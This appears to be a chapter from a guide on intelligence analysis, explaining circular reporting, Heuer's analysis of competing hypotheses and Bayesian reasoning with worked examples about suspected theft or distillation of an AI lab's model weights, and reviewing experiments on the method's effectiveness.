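> Three of our four sources report that a foreign service is preparing to steal Lab A's weights. The security firm's report is the most important because it is the only one with technical evidence, but the firm has a commercial interest and has not released most of its data. We do not know how the official and the former official learned of the plan. Lab A's statement does not contradict the other three sources, since it concerns past access to the weights rather than the service's plans. All four sources date from the last two months, and none has direct access to the service's orders.

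The analyst then asks the reporter and the former official where their information came from. It turns out that the unnamed official had read the firm's private report, and the former official had read the newspaper. The statement has to change:

> Our judgment that a foreign service is preparing to steal Lab A's weights depends on one security firm. The official and the former official were repeating the firm's conclusion, so they do not corroborate it. The firm has a commercial interest, and we know of no one else who has examined its evidence.

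This problem is called circular reporting. In the Admiralty code, the claim would have rated a 1, for confirmed by other sources, but it should now drop to a 2 or a 3.

The effect on the probability can be large. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that before seeing this evidence the analyst put the chance of an OC4 operation against Lab A in 2027 at 25 per cent (odds of 1 to 3), and its chance of success if mounted at 80 per cent. Suppose also that each of the three reports is three times as probable if the state is going to mount the operation as if it is not. Lab A's statement is about equally probable either way, so the analyst can leave it out.

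If the three reports are independent, each one multiplies the odds by three. The odds become 27 to 3, a 90 per cent chance of an operation. Multiplying that by 0.8 gives a 72 per cent chance of theft. If all three come from the security firm, the analyst should multiply by three only once. The odds are then 3 to 3, which is a 50 per cent chance of an operation and a 40 per cent chance of theft. The analyst should also have less confidence in the judgment, because so much depends on one company's work.

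The official's remark would still add something if the official had checked the firm's conclusion against intercepted messages before repeating it, though how much would depend on what the messages contained. Analysts can look for signs of copying, such as the same unusual detail or mistake in several reports, or a burst of similar claims soon after the first one. Often they will not be able to confirm where a claim came from, because reporters protect their sources. They can then work out the answer both ways, here 40 and 72 per cent, and tell the reader that the difference depends on where the official got the information.

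## Comparing explanations with analysis of competing hypotheses

Lab A can learn what happened from reliable sources and still not know why. ICD 203's fourth tradecraft standard requires analysts to assess plausible alternative explanations, but leaves the method to them. One widely used method is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer, a methods specialist at the CIA, developed in the mid- to late 1970s. The usual reference is his book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), which collects articles he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986.

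In the book's chapter on the method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer complains that most analysts start with the answer they suspect is right and check whether the evidence fits it. The evidence often does fit, but it may fit other answers just as well, as it did with Iraq's aluminium tubes.

Suppose that a rival company releases a model that closely resembles Lab A's best one. The rival may have stolen the weights, distilled the model from Lab A's outputs or developed its own independently. Lab A's investigators have three pieces of evidence:

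- Both models make the same odd errors, such as naming the same wrong author for an obscure poem.
- In the months before the release, a group of linked accounts sent Lab A's public service a huge number of queries.
- Lab A's logs show no unusual outbound traffic in that period.

### Heuer's eight steps

1. List the hypotheses. A group of people with different backgrounds should do this before anyone judges which ideas are plausible, because people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities.
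2. List the evidence, including assumptions and anything that is missing. For each hypothesis, the analyst asks what there should be to see if it is true. This is how the lack of outbound traffic gets onto the list.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Working along one row at a time, mark whether the item is consistent with each hypothesis, inconsistent with it or irrelevant. This makes the analyst test every item against all the hypotheses, and not only the favourite.
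4. Refine the table. Reword, add or merge hypotheses, and move evidence that does not help to choose between them to a separate list.
5. Work down the columns and try to reject each hypothesis. The one with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the most likely.
6. Find the few items on which the conclusion depends and check them again. They may be wrong, or someone may have planted them.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, since readers may need a plan in case the favourite is wrong.
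8. Say in advance which future events would change the conclusion. This makes it harder to explain them away later.

Heuer also warns against dropping a hypothesis at the first step merely because nothing supports it yet. In 1998 US intelligence reported no indication that India would soon test nuclear weapons, and India then tested them. Heuer argues that the analysts should have asked whether they could expect to see preparations if India was hiding them.

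### Evidence against each hypothesis

Evidence is *diagnostic* if it is more probable under one hypothesis than under another. Heuer gives the example of a fever, which shows a doctor that the patient is ill but does little to help identify the illness.

Suppose that Lab A's head of security suspects theft. The shared errors fit that suspicion, because a stolen copy would make the same mistakes as the original, but a distilled model would probably have learned many of them too. They are strong evidence against independent development but almost useless for choosing between theft and distillation.

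This is why step 5 tells analysts to look for evidence against each hypothesis. It is easy to compile a long list of facts that fit almost any reasonable explanation, whereas one solid fact that contradicts an explanation may be enough to reject it. The analyst's table might look like this:

| Evidence | Stolen weights | Distillation | Independent development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared odd errors | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
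| Heavy querying from linked accounts | Neutral | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| No unusual outbound traffic | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Inconsistencies | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The querying neither supports nor undermines the theft explanation, because a thief would not need to query the public service but might do so to check that the stolen copy works. Distillation ranks first among the explanations, theft second and independent development last.

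None of these inconsistencies is conclusive, because a thief could have evaded the logs or copied the weights from a customer's data centre. Heuer called the count of inconsistencies only a rough ranking that should not dictate the conclusion. He also saw the table as a record of the analyst's reasoning. If two analysts disagree about the rival's model, they can look for the cell they filled in differently.

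### The same case with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The analyst starts with a *prior* for each hypothesis, its probability before considering the evidence, and then estimates how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true.

Suppose that the analyst knows only that the two models are similar, and gives theft a prior of 0.01, distillation 0.39 and independent development 0.60. Theft is low because it is difficult and distillation is a cheaper way to get much of the benefit. Independent development is high because AI companies use similar methods and much of the same public text. The analyst then estimates the probability of each piece of evidence:

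| Evidence | If stolen | If distilled | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared odd errors | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Heavy querying from linked accounts | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| No unusual outbound traffic | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

It may help to imagine 100,000 cases in which a rival's model resembles a lab's this closely. By the priors, 1,000 of them are thefts. Shared errors appear in 900 of those, heavy querying in 270 of the 900, and no unusual traffic in 135 of the 270. The same sums for all three hypotheses give:

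| | Stolen weights | Distillation | Independent development |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,000 | 39,000 | 60,000 |
| With shared errors | 900 | 31,200 | 6,000 |
| And heavy querying | 270 | 28,080 | 600 |
| And no unusual traffic | 135 | 26,676 | 570 |
| Share of the remaining cases | 0.5% | 97.4% | 2.1% |

Lab A's case is one of the 27,381 that remain, and 135 of those are thefts, so the probability of theft is about 0.5 per cent. In symbols, for a hypothesis H and evidence E:

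P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) ÷ P(E)

P(H | E) is the probability of hypothesis H given evidence E. P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, is the sum of P(H) × P(E | H) over all the hypotheses. For theft, the numerator is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.00135, and P(E) is 0.27381.

People often confuse P(H | E) with P(E | H). If the rival stole the weights, there is a 90 per cent chance of shared errors, but that doesn't mean shared errors make theft 90 per cent likely. After the first row of evidence, only 900 of the 38,100 remaining cases are thefts, or 2.4 per cent.

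### Why the two methods disagree

Both methods rank distillation first, but ACH ranks theft above independent development, while independent development is about four times as probable as theft when calculated with Bayes' rule.

The priors alone cause this reversal. If each hypothesis starts at one third, the results are 16.3 per cent for theft, 82.6 for distillation and 1.1 for independent development, the same order as in ACH. The three pieces of evidence are together about 14 times as probable under theft as under independent development, but the analyst began by thinking independent development 60 times as probable as theft, so it remains the more probable of the two.

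ACH's count does not account for priors. Since Heuer lets analysts list assumptions as evidence, the analyst could add a row for the assumption that thefts of weights are rare and mark it inconsistent with theft. Theft and independent development would then tie at two inconsistencies each. That is an improvement, but the count would still give odds of 60 to 1 the same weight as one ambiguous entry about network traffic.

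The count also leaves out how strongly each item weighs against a hypothesis. This doesn't affect the order here, but it easily could in other cases. Suppose one hypothesis is inconsistent with a single item, which would have a probability of 0.01 if that hypothesis were true, and another is inconsistent with two items, which would each have a probability of 0.5. ACH ranks the first hypothesis higher, although the second makes those items 25 times as probable (0.25 against 0.01).

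Even in Lab A's table, the labels are misleading. The table counts the missing traffic, but not the querying, against theft, even though the querying is better evidence that the rival distilled the model rather than stole it. The querying is three times as probable under distillation as under theft, while the missing traffic is not quite twice as probable. An analyst could just as reasonably mark the querying as inconsistent with theft, which would produce a tie for second place.

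Some versions of ACH weight the evidence. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, WCry and Lazarus (ACH part 2)* (Stirparo, 2017) describes one in which a hypothesis loses one point for each inconsistent item, multiplied by weights for the item's credibility and relevance. Each weight is 0.707 for a low rating, 1 for medium and 1.414 for high, so a hypothesis can lose between half a point and two points per inconsistency. This stops a rumour from counting as much as a verified log. But an item's weights are the same under every hypothesis, so they cannot represent that it is a little surprising under one and nearly impossible under another, and they don't supply priors for the hypotheses.

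Heuer's chapter mentions putting probabilities in the matrix cells as an optional refinement, but it is hard to know what numbers to use. Nobody has data on a large sample of suspiciously similar models, so a prior of 0.01 is just the analyst's opinion.

*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic* (Pope and Jøsang, 2005) recommends equal priors for events that can happen only once, and listing any reason to favour a hypothesis as evidence instead. This guards against double counting. If the analyst had chosen 0.39 for distillation partly because of the linked accounts, the querying would count in both the prior and the evidence. But equal priors depend on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. Splitting distillation into "through the rival's own accounts" and "through a reseller" would cut theft's prior from a third to a quarter, though nothing about theft has changed.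 Equal priors also make theft, a rare and difficult crime, start out as likely as ordinary engineering.

It is probably better to guess the priors honestly and then vary them. If the analyst raises theft's prior to 10 per cent and reduces the other two in proportion, theft's posterior probability is about 5 per cent. Distillation is still by far the best explanation, but a lab might well want to investigate a 5 per cent chance that its weights were stolen.

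### Linked evidence and incomplete lists

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent of each other under each hypothesis. Suppose the investigators also notice that both models use the same odd phrases, and they assign this the same probabilities as the shared errors. If they count the phrases as new evidence, independent development drops to 0.3 per cent, below theft at 0.6 per cent. But the errors and the phrases may both come from one batch of public text that both companies used. Anyone who had seen the errors would then expect the phrases too, so the phrases would add almost nothing. ACH has the same problem, because counting the phrases separately would give independent development a third inconsistency.

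Valtorta, Huhns and colleagues (2005), in *Extending Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Method to Support Complex Decision Analysis*, propose replacing the table with a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which facts affect which others. For Lab A, the analyst could add "both companies used the same text" as a separate item, with arrows to the errors and the phrases. The analyst then needs more probabilities, which are hard to estimate. Valtorta and colleagues suggest starting the probability of each linked item at one divided by the number of items in the table. This value doesn't depend on the facts of the case, and they stress that analysts should refine it. They had not yet tried the method in real intelligence work.

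A missing hypothesis is harder to deal with. Bayes' rule divides 100 per cent among the hypotheses the analyst lists, so the result cannot show that the true one is missing. Lab A's investigators may have overlooked the possibility that a former employee took its training data to the rival. Suppose this hypothesis has a prior of 5 per cent, and the three pieces of evidence have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.95 if it is true. Its posterior probability is then 1.4 per cent, nearly three times the figure for stolen weights.

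To reduce the risk of missing an explanation, Heuer recommends brainstorming hypotheses in a mixed group. Analysts can also keep a column for "something else", though it is hard to estimate how probable the evidence would be under an explanation nobody has thought of. If the evidence is improbable under every hypothesis on the list, the list may be missing the right one. Here, the three items of evidence together have a probability of 68 per cent under the distillation hypothesis, so they don't give that warning.

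Hypotheses can also overlap. The rival could have distilled Lab A's model last year and stolen the weights this year. Pope and Jøsang require a list on which exactly one hypothesis is true, so the analyst would have to use "theft only", "distillation only", "both" and "neither". Valtorta and colleagues instead give each hypothesis its own yes-or-no entry in the network, which allows several to be true at once. Either approach is better than ignoring the overlap, because Lab A could wrongly conclude from "97.4 per cent distillation" that its weights probably weren't stolen if some of that figure covers cases in which the rival did both.

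### Planted evidence

In February 2018, hackers attacked the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, with software that wiped files. The software contained a Rich header, a hidden record of the tools used to build it. The header was identical to one in malware from the Lazarus Group, a hacking team linked to North Korea.

Securelist, the research site of the security firm Kaspersky, explains how the firm's researchers proved that the header was fake. The header described a program built with Visual Studio 6, an old Microsoft programming tool, but the code used a file that didn't exist when that tool came out and contained start-up code that only the 2010 version produces. The hackers had copied the header from a Lazarus program. The researchers then found another version of the wiper, apparently compiled in a hurry after the attack on the hotels, in which the hackers had forgotten to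 fake the header.

Kaspersky's two accounts differ on how close the trick came to fooling the company's researchers. According to *The Olympic False Flag*, the header and other similarities led them to a preliminary conclusion that Lazarus was responsible. On Securelist, they write that it felt like a false flag from the beginning. IT Pro's *Kaspersky* (2018) reported that US intelligence sources blamed Russian military spies posing as North Koreans.

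An analyst who compared only "Lazarus" with "some other group" would have found the header very persuasive, because another group's work is unlikely to contain it by chance. The header is much less useful once the list includes "another group posing as Lazarus", because that group would add it on purpose.

Stech and Elsässer (2004), in *Midway Revisited*, adapted ACH to include such hypotheses. As Pope and Jøsang describe it, they were concerned that analysts ask how likely a hypothesis is given the evidence, but forget to ask how often the evidence appears when the hypothesis is false. In their example, an analyst detects krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country and concludes that the country is enriching uranium. But oil companies also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, so the gas might well be there anyway. Pope and Jøsang reply that Stech and Elsässer read Heuer too narrowly, since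 the original method lets analysts reason in either direction. That is fair, but the original method doesn't stop an analyst from choosing the wrong direction.

Flaws in a story can be evidence of deception. *Shiny Object?*, a report by the security firm ThreatConnect, compares two explanations of Guccifer 2.0, an online persona who claimed in 2016 to have acted alone in hacking the US Democratic National Committee. Either he was an independent activist or Russia had invented him to draw attention away from its own hackers. He said he was Romanian but didn't seem to write like a native speaker, and he appeared only after another firm had blamed Russia. These details fit a hastily invented persona better than a real activist. ThreatConnect judged a Russian deception most likely, while calling the evidence strong but circumstantial.

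A thief who had stolen Lab A's weights could try something similar by sending masses of queries from linked accounts, so that investigators would blame distillation. If every thief did this and always managed to hide the outbound traffic, the probabilities of the last two pieces of evidence under theft would rise to 1. The probability of theft would then rise from 0.5 per cent to only about 3 per cent, because the prior is 1 per cent.

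Analysts can also be too quick to suspect deception, as they were over Iraq's tubes, because a deception hypothesis can explain almost any evidence. Kaspersky's researchers did better because they found a contradiction in the file itself. Lab A's investigators could similarly check whether the linked accounts asked questions useful for training a model. Random or repetitive questions would suggest that someone sent them only to make it look as if they were collecting training data.

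### ACH and the WannaCry attack

Security researchers have also used ACH to work out who was behind a cyberattack. In May 2017 WannaCry, a program that locked files and demanded payment, infected hundreds of thousands of computers and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Within days the security firm Digital Shadows, now ReliaQuest, published an ACH with four hypotheses: skilled criminals, unskilled criminals, a state that wanted to cause disruption, and a state that wanted to discredit the US National Security Agency (NSA). In its analysis, unskilled criminals were the most plausible.

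Other researchers had already noticed that an early version of WannaCry shared some code with Lazarus malware. Digital Shadows considered this insufficient evidence because hackers can steal, leak or sell code, so it did not give Lazarus its own column.

Stirparo, a security researcher, redid the analysis about two weeks later. He found an apparent arithmetic error that had favored the hypothesis of unskilled criminals, though it still ranked first after he corrected the error. He then added new evidence and three hypotheses, including Lazarus. The hypothesis that now clearly ranked first was someone who wanted to expose how many computers the NSA had broken into, while Lazarus was among three that clearly ranked lowest. He reasoned that a group that wanted money should have unlocked the files of victims who paid, and that WannaCry's payment bug seemed too clumsy for Lazarus. A third ACH,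 in SC Magazine's *WannaCry attribution*, appeared under a headline that pointed to a Russian.

In September 2018 US prosecutors made public the charges they had filed in June against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, over WannaCry and other attacks. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*, he belonged to Lazarus, and investigators had linked the attacks through shared code, internet addresses, and email and social media accounts. No court has tested these accusations, and some specialists had doubted that North Korea was responsible. After a White House adviser blamed the country in December 2017, Cybereason's *Breaking the mold* still held that the North Korean government probably wasn't behind WannaCry. If the prosecutors are right, all three ACH analyses pointed to the wrong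 culprit.

They had much less evidence than the FBI, so this isn't a fair test of the method. Experiments with working analysts are a better test, and they have given ACH little support. Still, the scoring probably made the result worse. Stirparo treated clumsy work as inconsistent with Lazarus, but this was weak evidence because good hackers sometimes make mistakes. The shared code was the main evidence for Lazarus, but it could not improve that hypothesis's score because the count includes only inconsistencies. At most, it could have worsened the scores of the other hypotheses. The top-ranked hypothesis also changed when Stirparo added hypotheses and evidence, which suggests that neither ranking deserved much trust.

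The researchers were right not to treat shared code as proof. The security specialist Robert M. Lee describes how some people blamed North Korea for attacks with another program, Ryuk. Ryuk was linked to a program called Hermes, Hermes to Lazarus, and Lazarus to North Korea. Even if each link had an 80 per cent chance of holding for a given attack, the whole chain would hold only about half the time. Analysts can treat shared code as moderate evidence if they use Bayes' rule, but not if they use ACH's count.

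### Past events and future capability

ACH works best when something has already happened and the analyst has to choose between a few explanations, as with the rival's model. Each explanation implies certain traces, which the analyst can look for. Heuer also applied the method to future events. In his worked example, he uses it to assess whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993.

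Analysis of competing hypotheses is less useful for estimating what an attacker could do. Suppose an analyst asks whether an OC4 operation could steal the weights from Lab A at SL3, and lists the hypotheses as "it would succeed" and "it would fail". Almost everything known about Lab A's defences is consistent with both, because the result also depends on the attackers' skill and luck. The analyst needs a probability, like the 27 per cent in the earlier example of a three-step theft, which comes from estimating the chance of success at each step and not from counting inconsistencies.

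ACH can still help with other parts of the question about 2027, such as who broke into Lab A's supplier and why. The intruder could have been a foreign service preparing to steal the weights, the same service looking for something else, or criminals using similar tools. An analyst can use ACH to compare these explanations, preferably with probabilities in the cells, and use the result to revise the 25 per cent chance that a state will mount an operation at all.

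## Deciding whether to use analysis of competing hypotheses

In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer calls his method a "surprisingly effective, proven process", and British and American government manuals recommend it. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) points out that the American manual cites no evidence for its claims. Most experiments on the method have found little or no benefit, and a few suggest it does some harm.

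A technique like this could help in three ways. It could reduce *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek out and overweight evidence for what one already believes. It could make probabilities *coherent*, meaning they obey the rules of probability. For example, if exactly one of several hypotheses must be true, their probabilities should add up to 100 per cent. It could also make probabilities more accurate. An unbiased analyst can still be wrong, and probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent are coherent even if the right ones are 10, 20 and 70.

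### Confirmation bias

Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) describe a 1989 study of Army intelligence analysts that shows the bias in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*. Pairs of analysts predicted which of three routes an enemy would use to attack, then read three batches of 15 reports. In each batch, three reports supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other, and nine were neutral. Although the evidence favored neither of these routes, the analysts tended to become more confident in their initial choice.

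Cheikes and colleagues then tested whether ACH helps, in an experiment the same team later published in a journal as Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008). They asked 24 employees of a large research company to assess why a gun turret on the battleship USS Iowa exploded in 1989. Nobody has settled whether the crew rammed the powder in too hard, static electricity set it off, or the gun captain planted a device.

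The participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds, and after each round they divided 100 points among the three explanations. Half of them, chosen at random, took an ACH tutorial first and rated each piece of evidence against each explanation as they read it. The others rated the evidence at the end.

The researchers measured bias as the correlation between people's confidence in an explanation after one round and how strongly they thought the next round's evidence supported it. A correlation of 0 would mean that earlier beliefs had no influence.

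| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| No experience as an intelligence analyst | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| Experience as an intelligence analyst | 0.30 | 0.18 |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. ACH seems to have helped beginners, while the experienced analysts were less biased to begin with and gained nothing. But each of the four groups had only five or seven people, so the result for beginners might not hold up in a larger experiment.

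People usually recognised unwelcome evidence, and the bias came mostly from giving it less weight. Out of 984 ratings of evidence that bore on an explanation, only 14 pointed the opposite way from the researchers' own.

Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, cite a 2019 experiment in which Whitesmith gave people an intelligence scenario to analyse. ACH reduced neither their confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which they read the evidence.

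The most detailed test involved 50 UK intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Half, chosen at random, had half a day of training in ACH and then had to use it. The other half could use any approach and had the training afterwards. Mandel and colleagues analysed the probabilities the analysts gave, and *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examines their written work.

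The analysts had to work out which of four invented tribes a prisoner belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 traits were in each tribe, and which of those traits the prisoner had. Analysts who used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) showed about as much confirmation bias as untrained analysts. Only four of the 20 untrained analysts whose method the researchers could classify, and one of the 25 ACH users, relied solely on supporting evidence.

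Researchers have also given 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets tables in which the evidence was already marked as consistent or inconsistent. Judging by their choices, about two thirds weighed both kinds of evidence, 19 per cent used only the supporting evidence and 15 per cent used only the contradicting evidence. In a companion experiment with 161 people at a British university, participants relied less on supporting evidence alone when the hypotheses ran down the side of the table and the evidence across the top, the reverse of Heuer's layout.

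Analysts may therefore have less of this bias than Heuer thought. But participants had no prior beliefs about the invented tribes in these puzzles, so the puzzles don't test how an analyst who has argued for years that a certain state is behind most attacks on AI labs treats new evidence.

### Coherence

The prisoner must belong to one of the four tribes, so an analyst's probabilities for them should total 100 per cent. Mandel and colleagues found that the average total was 154 per cent without ACH and 177 per cent with it. The gap between the groups could be due to chance, but both totals are far too high. When the analysts judged only whether the prisoner came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, the totals were close to 100 per cent in both groups.

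In another experiment, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) asked people playing the part of analysts to judge probabilities before and after using ACH. The judgments were less coherent afterwards, according to Karvetski and Mandel's summary of the results.

For a test with more realistic evidence, Karvetski and Mandel recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and gave them six cases of graffiti, each by either a gang member or a street artist. Each suspect had a police background check, with a finding such as "likely a street artist", and claims from two informants with Admiralty grades such as A1 or F3. Participants first stated what probability they attached to each term and grade, so the researchers could use Bayes' rule to calculate what each person's own numbers implied.

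The ACH users did no better on any measure of coherence. Each case had only two possible explanations, but in both groups the probabilities people gave them added up to more than 100 per cent, by 13 to 21 points on average depending on the case. Both groups were also far too cautious. After the researchers scaled the answers to total 100 per cent, the answers were on average 13 points away from 50 per cent, while people's own numbers implied they should have been 33 points away.

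The six cases formed three pairs in which the same evidence pointed in opposite directions, so a consistent person would give mirror-image answers to each pair. Answers missed this standard by an average of 22 points with ACH and 18 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. A claim they thought equally likely to be true or false still moved their scores about a third as much as one they thought certain.

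These cases had no right answer, so the results don't show directly whether ACH affects accuracy.

### Accuracy

The tribe puzzle has a right answer. If the traits are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives the probabilities in the last row of this table. The middle row shows what they would be if the tribes were all the same size.

| | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
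| Share of the population | 5% | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| Probability from the traits alone | 36% | 16% | 33% | 15% |
| Probability from both | 8% | 15% | 46% | 31% |

The analysts' probabilities were off by an average of 21 percentage points without ACH and 26 with it. Random numbers would have been off by 33. Mandel and colleagues describe this as a small detrimental effect of ACH, but the difference is not statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is only that ACH did not help. Nine of the 25 ACH users thought Conda was the most likely tribe, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who reached a conclusion.

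The written work suggests why the ACH users did so badly. Only three of the 25 took the tribes' sizes into account, compared with 13 of the 25 untrained analysts. These sizes are the priors, and an analyst who ignores them will tend to choose Acanda, the least likely tribe.

ACH's count of inconsistencies doesn't help either. Suppose an analyst marks a trait as inconsistent with a tribe if at most a quarter of the tribe's members would match the prisoner on it. Every tribe then has five inconsistencies. Two of the traits are inconsistent with all four tribes, and dropping them, as Heuer recommends in his fourth step, leaves each tribe with three. Finer scores can break some of these ties, depending on where the analyst sets the cutoffs. In the experiment, 20 of the 25 ACH users had at least two tribes tied, compared with three of the 16 untrained analysts who ranked all four tribes.

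The one clear benefit of ACH was that its users were much better at judging which traits were useful for identifying the tribe. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with an objective measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the untrained group. Yet better raters were more accurate about the tribe only in the untrained group. Mandel and colleagues suggest that ACH users learned which evidence mattered and then lost that information by adding up crude scores.

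Cheikes and colleagues mention an earlier test, by Folker in 1999, in which ACH helped intelligence analysts with one problem but not another.

Replacing ACH with Bayes' rule may not help. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) tested both ACH and a technique based on Bayes' rule, and neither improved accuracy. A correct formula is not enough if people supply it with poor estimates. Training may help more. Karvetski and Mandel cite a 2015 experiment in which analysts often judged one answer more probable and then chose the other. Before training, 53 per cent avoided this on all eight problems. After a short course in drawing trees of imaginary cases, much like the 100,000 cases used earlier for Lab A, 83 per cent did.

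### Adjusting and averaging probabilities

Mandel and colleagues had more success when they corrected the analysts' answers afterwards. They first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, which cut the average error from 23 points to 15. They then averaged the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts, which cut the error to 9 points. Averaging the answers of just three analysts achieved most of that further gain.

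Suppose that three analysts judge how a rival came to have a model so much like Lab A's:

| | Stolen weights | Distillation | Independent development | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 6% | 96% | 18% | 120% |
| Analyst 2 | 15% | 90% | 45% | 150% |
| Analyst 3 | 48% | 80% | 32% | 160% |
| Analyst 1, adjusted | 5% | 80% | 15% | 100% |
| Analyst 2, adjusted | 10% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| Analyst 3, adjusted | 30% | 50% | 20% | 100% |
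| Average of the adjusted answers | 15% | 63% | 22% | 100% |

Adjusting an answer means dividing it by the analyst's total. Analyst 2's 15 per cent for theft becomes 15 ÷ 1.5, or 10 per cent. If the right probabilities were 10, 70 and 20 per cent, the analysts' average error would be about 16 points before adjustment and 9 after it. The averaged answer would be off by only 4 points, because Analyst 3's estimate for distillation is too low and Analyst 1's is too high, so the errors partly cancel.

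Mandel and colleagues mainly used a different adjustment, which finds the coherent set of numbers closest to the original ones. In simple cases this means subtracting the same amount from every answer, so 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent become 15, 25, 35 and 25. Dividing by the total did slightly better on their data, with an error of 13 points instead of 15. Dividing by the total is also safer for unlikely hypotheses, because the other method can reduce them to zero. It would change Analyst 2's answers to 0, 72.5 and 27.5 per cent, which would rule out theft.

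The 61 per cent figure makes the gain look larger than it is. Someone who knew nothing about the prisoner and answered 25 per cent for every tribe would have been off by only 13.5 points, less than the typical analyst even after the researchers' main adjustment. Averaging also cut the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount, because averages of random answers approach 25 per cent for each tribe.

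The analysts' combined answer was still better than an equal split, so it contained information about the prisoner. Averaging more analysts' answers also steadily improved the ranking of the tribes, while averaging more random answers did not.

For Lab A, an equal split would be a bad answer, since theft of the weights is much less likely than the alternatives. Analysts there should expect a smaller gain from averaging, or perhaps none if all three make the same mistake, such as overestimating the chance of theft because they forget how rare it is.

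### Less rigid alternatives

Analysts may not need a strict procedure to organise their evidence. In the tribe experiment, 16 of the 25 untrained analysts drew a table without being told to.

Dhami and colleagues describe several other ways to support an analyst's reasoning. One is to ask people how they would have reacted if the same evidence had pointed the other way, which makes them less likely to dismiss evidence they dislike. Another is a video game that measures the player's confirmation bias, explains it and gives practice in avoiding it. A single session reduced the bias for at least two months.

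A third approach, Arg-ACH, extends ACH by prompting users to state their conclusions, their premises and the questions a critic might raise. In a study of 20 students, those using Arg-ACH searched more thoroughly and stated more of their assumptions than those using ordinary ACH. Dhami and colleagues note that it is unclear whether Arg-ACH would make judgments less biased or more accurate.

The first of these takes about a minute for an analyst who suspects that a foreign service broke into Lab A's supplier. The analyst asks whether, if the intruder had instead used tools that criminals favour, they would have counted that as evidence against the foreign service's involvement or said that spies can use any tools they like.

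### The case for ACH

Defenders of ACH can fairly object that the tribe puzzle is nothing like intelligence work, because the analysts had a complete list of hypotheses and exact figures, and the prisoner had taken a truth serum. Mandel and colleagues reply that there is no compelling reason to expect ACH to help with messy problems when it fails on a tidy one. Their reply is only partly convincing, because generating hypotheses and keeping track of a lot of evidence are two of ACH's main purposes, and a puzzle with four given answers and 12 traits hardly tests either. The puzzle was also unusually unfavorable to ACH's count, which left all four answers tied. The Iowa experiment, with 60 pieces of conflicting evidence, came closer to real work, but it was very small.

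Another objection is that the analysts had only just learned the method. They did not follow it closely. Only five of the 25 ACH users chose a tribe based solely on the inconsistent evidence, as they had been taught, and 19 also counted the supporting evidence. Only one scored all the evidence by a consistent rule. More practice might fix this, but counting inconsistencies would still leave out the sizes of the tribes, and an analyst who followed the instructions perfectly could still get a four-way tie.

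Heuer also recommended ACH for teams, but the participants in these experiments worked alone. Dhami and colleagues describe one study of teams, in which nine groups of three students all used ACH. Every group showed confirmation bias, and it was stronger in groups whose members started with similar beliefs. This supports Heuer's advice to mix people with different views, but the study can't show whether ACH made a difference because no group worked without it.

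The best argument for ACH is probably the record it leaves for reviewers and colleagues. Dhami and colleagues' data give this some support. The researchers could compare the conclusions of all 25 ACH users with the tables that led to them, but could do this for only 16 of the untrained analysts. ACH users were also much more likely to check whether their conclusion would hold if their assumptions changed (15 of 25, against one of 25), although their instructions included this step.

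However, nine of the 25 ACH users reached a conclusion that did not match their own final table, while all 16 untrained analysts were consistent. A reviewer who assumed that the table explained the conclusion would have been wrong in those nine cases. A reviewer who compared the two would have caught the mismatch, which is harder to do when the analyst has not written down the reasoning. None of these experiments measured whether reviewers find more mistakes when they have an ACH table to read.

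Even a carefully completed table can hide how much the ranking depends on small scoring choices. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five pieces of evidence count weakly against hypothesis A and that three count more strongly against B. All three give A a total of 5, but they differ on when evidence deserves a 2 instead of a 1, so their totals for B are 6, 5 and 3. Because the hypothesis with the lower total ranks first, the first analyst favors A, the second has a tie and the third favors B, although they see the evidence in almost the same way.

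### Using ACH on threats to AI labs

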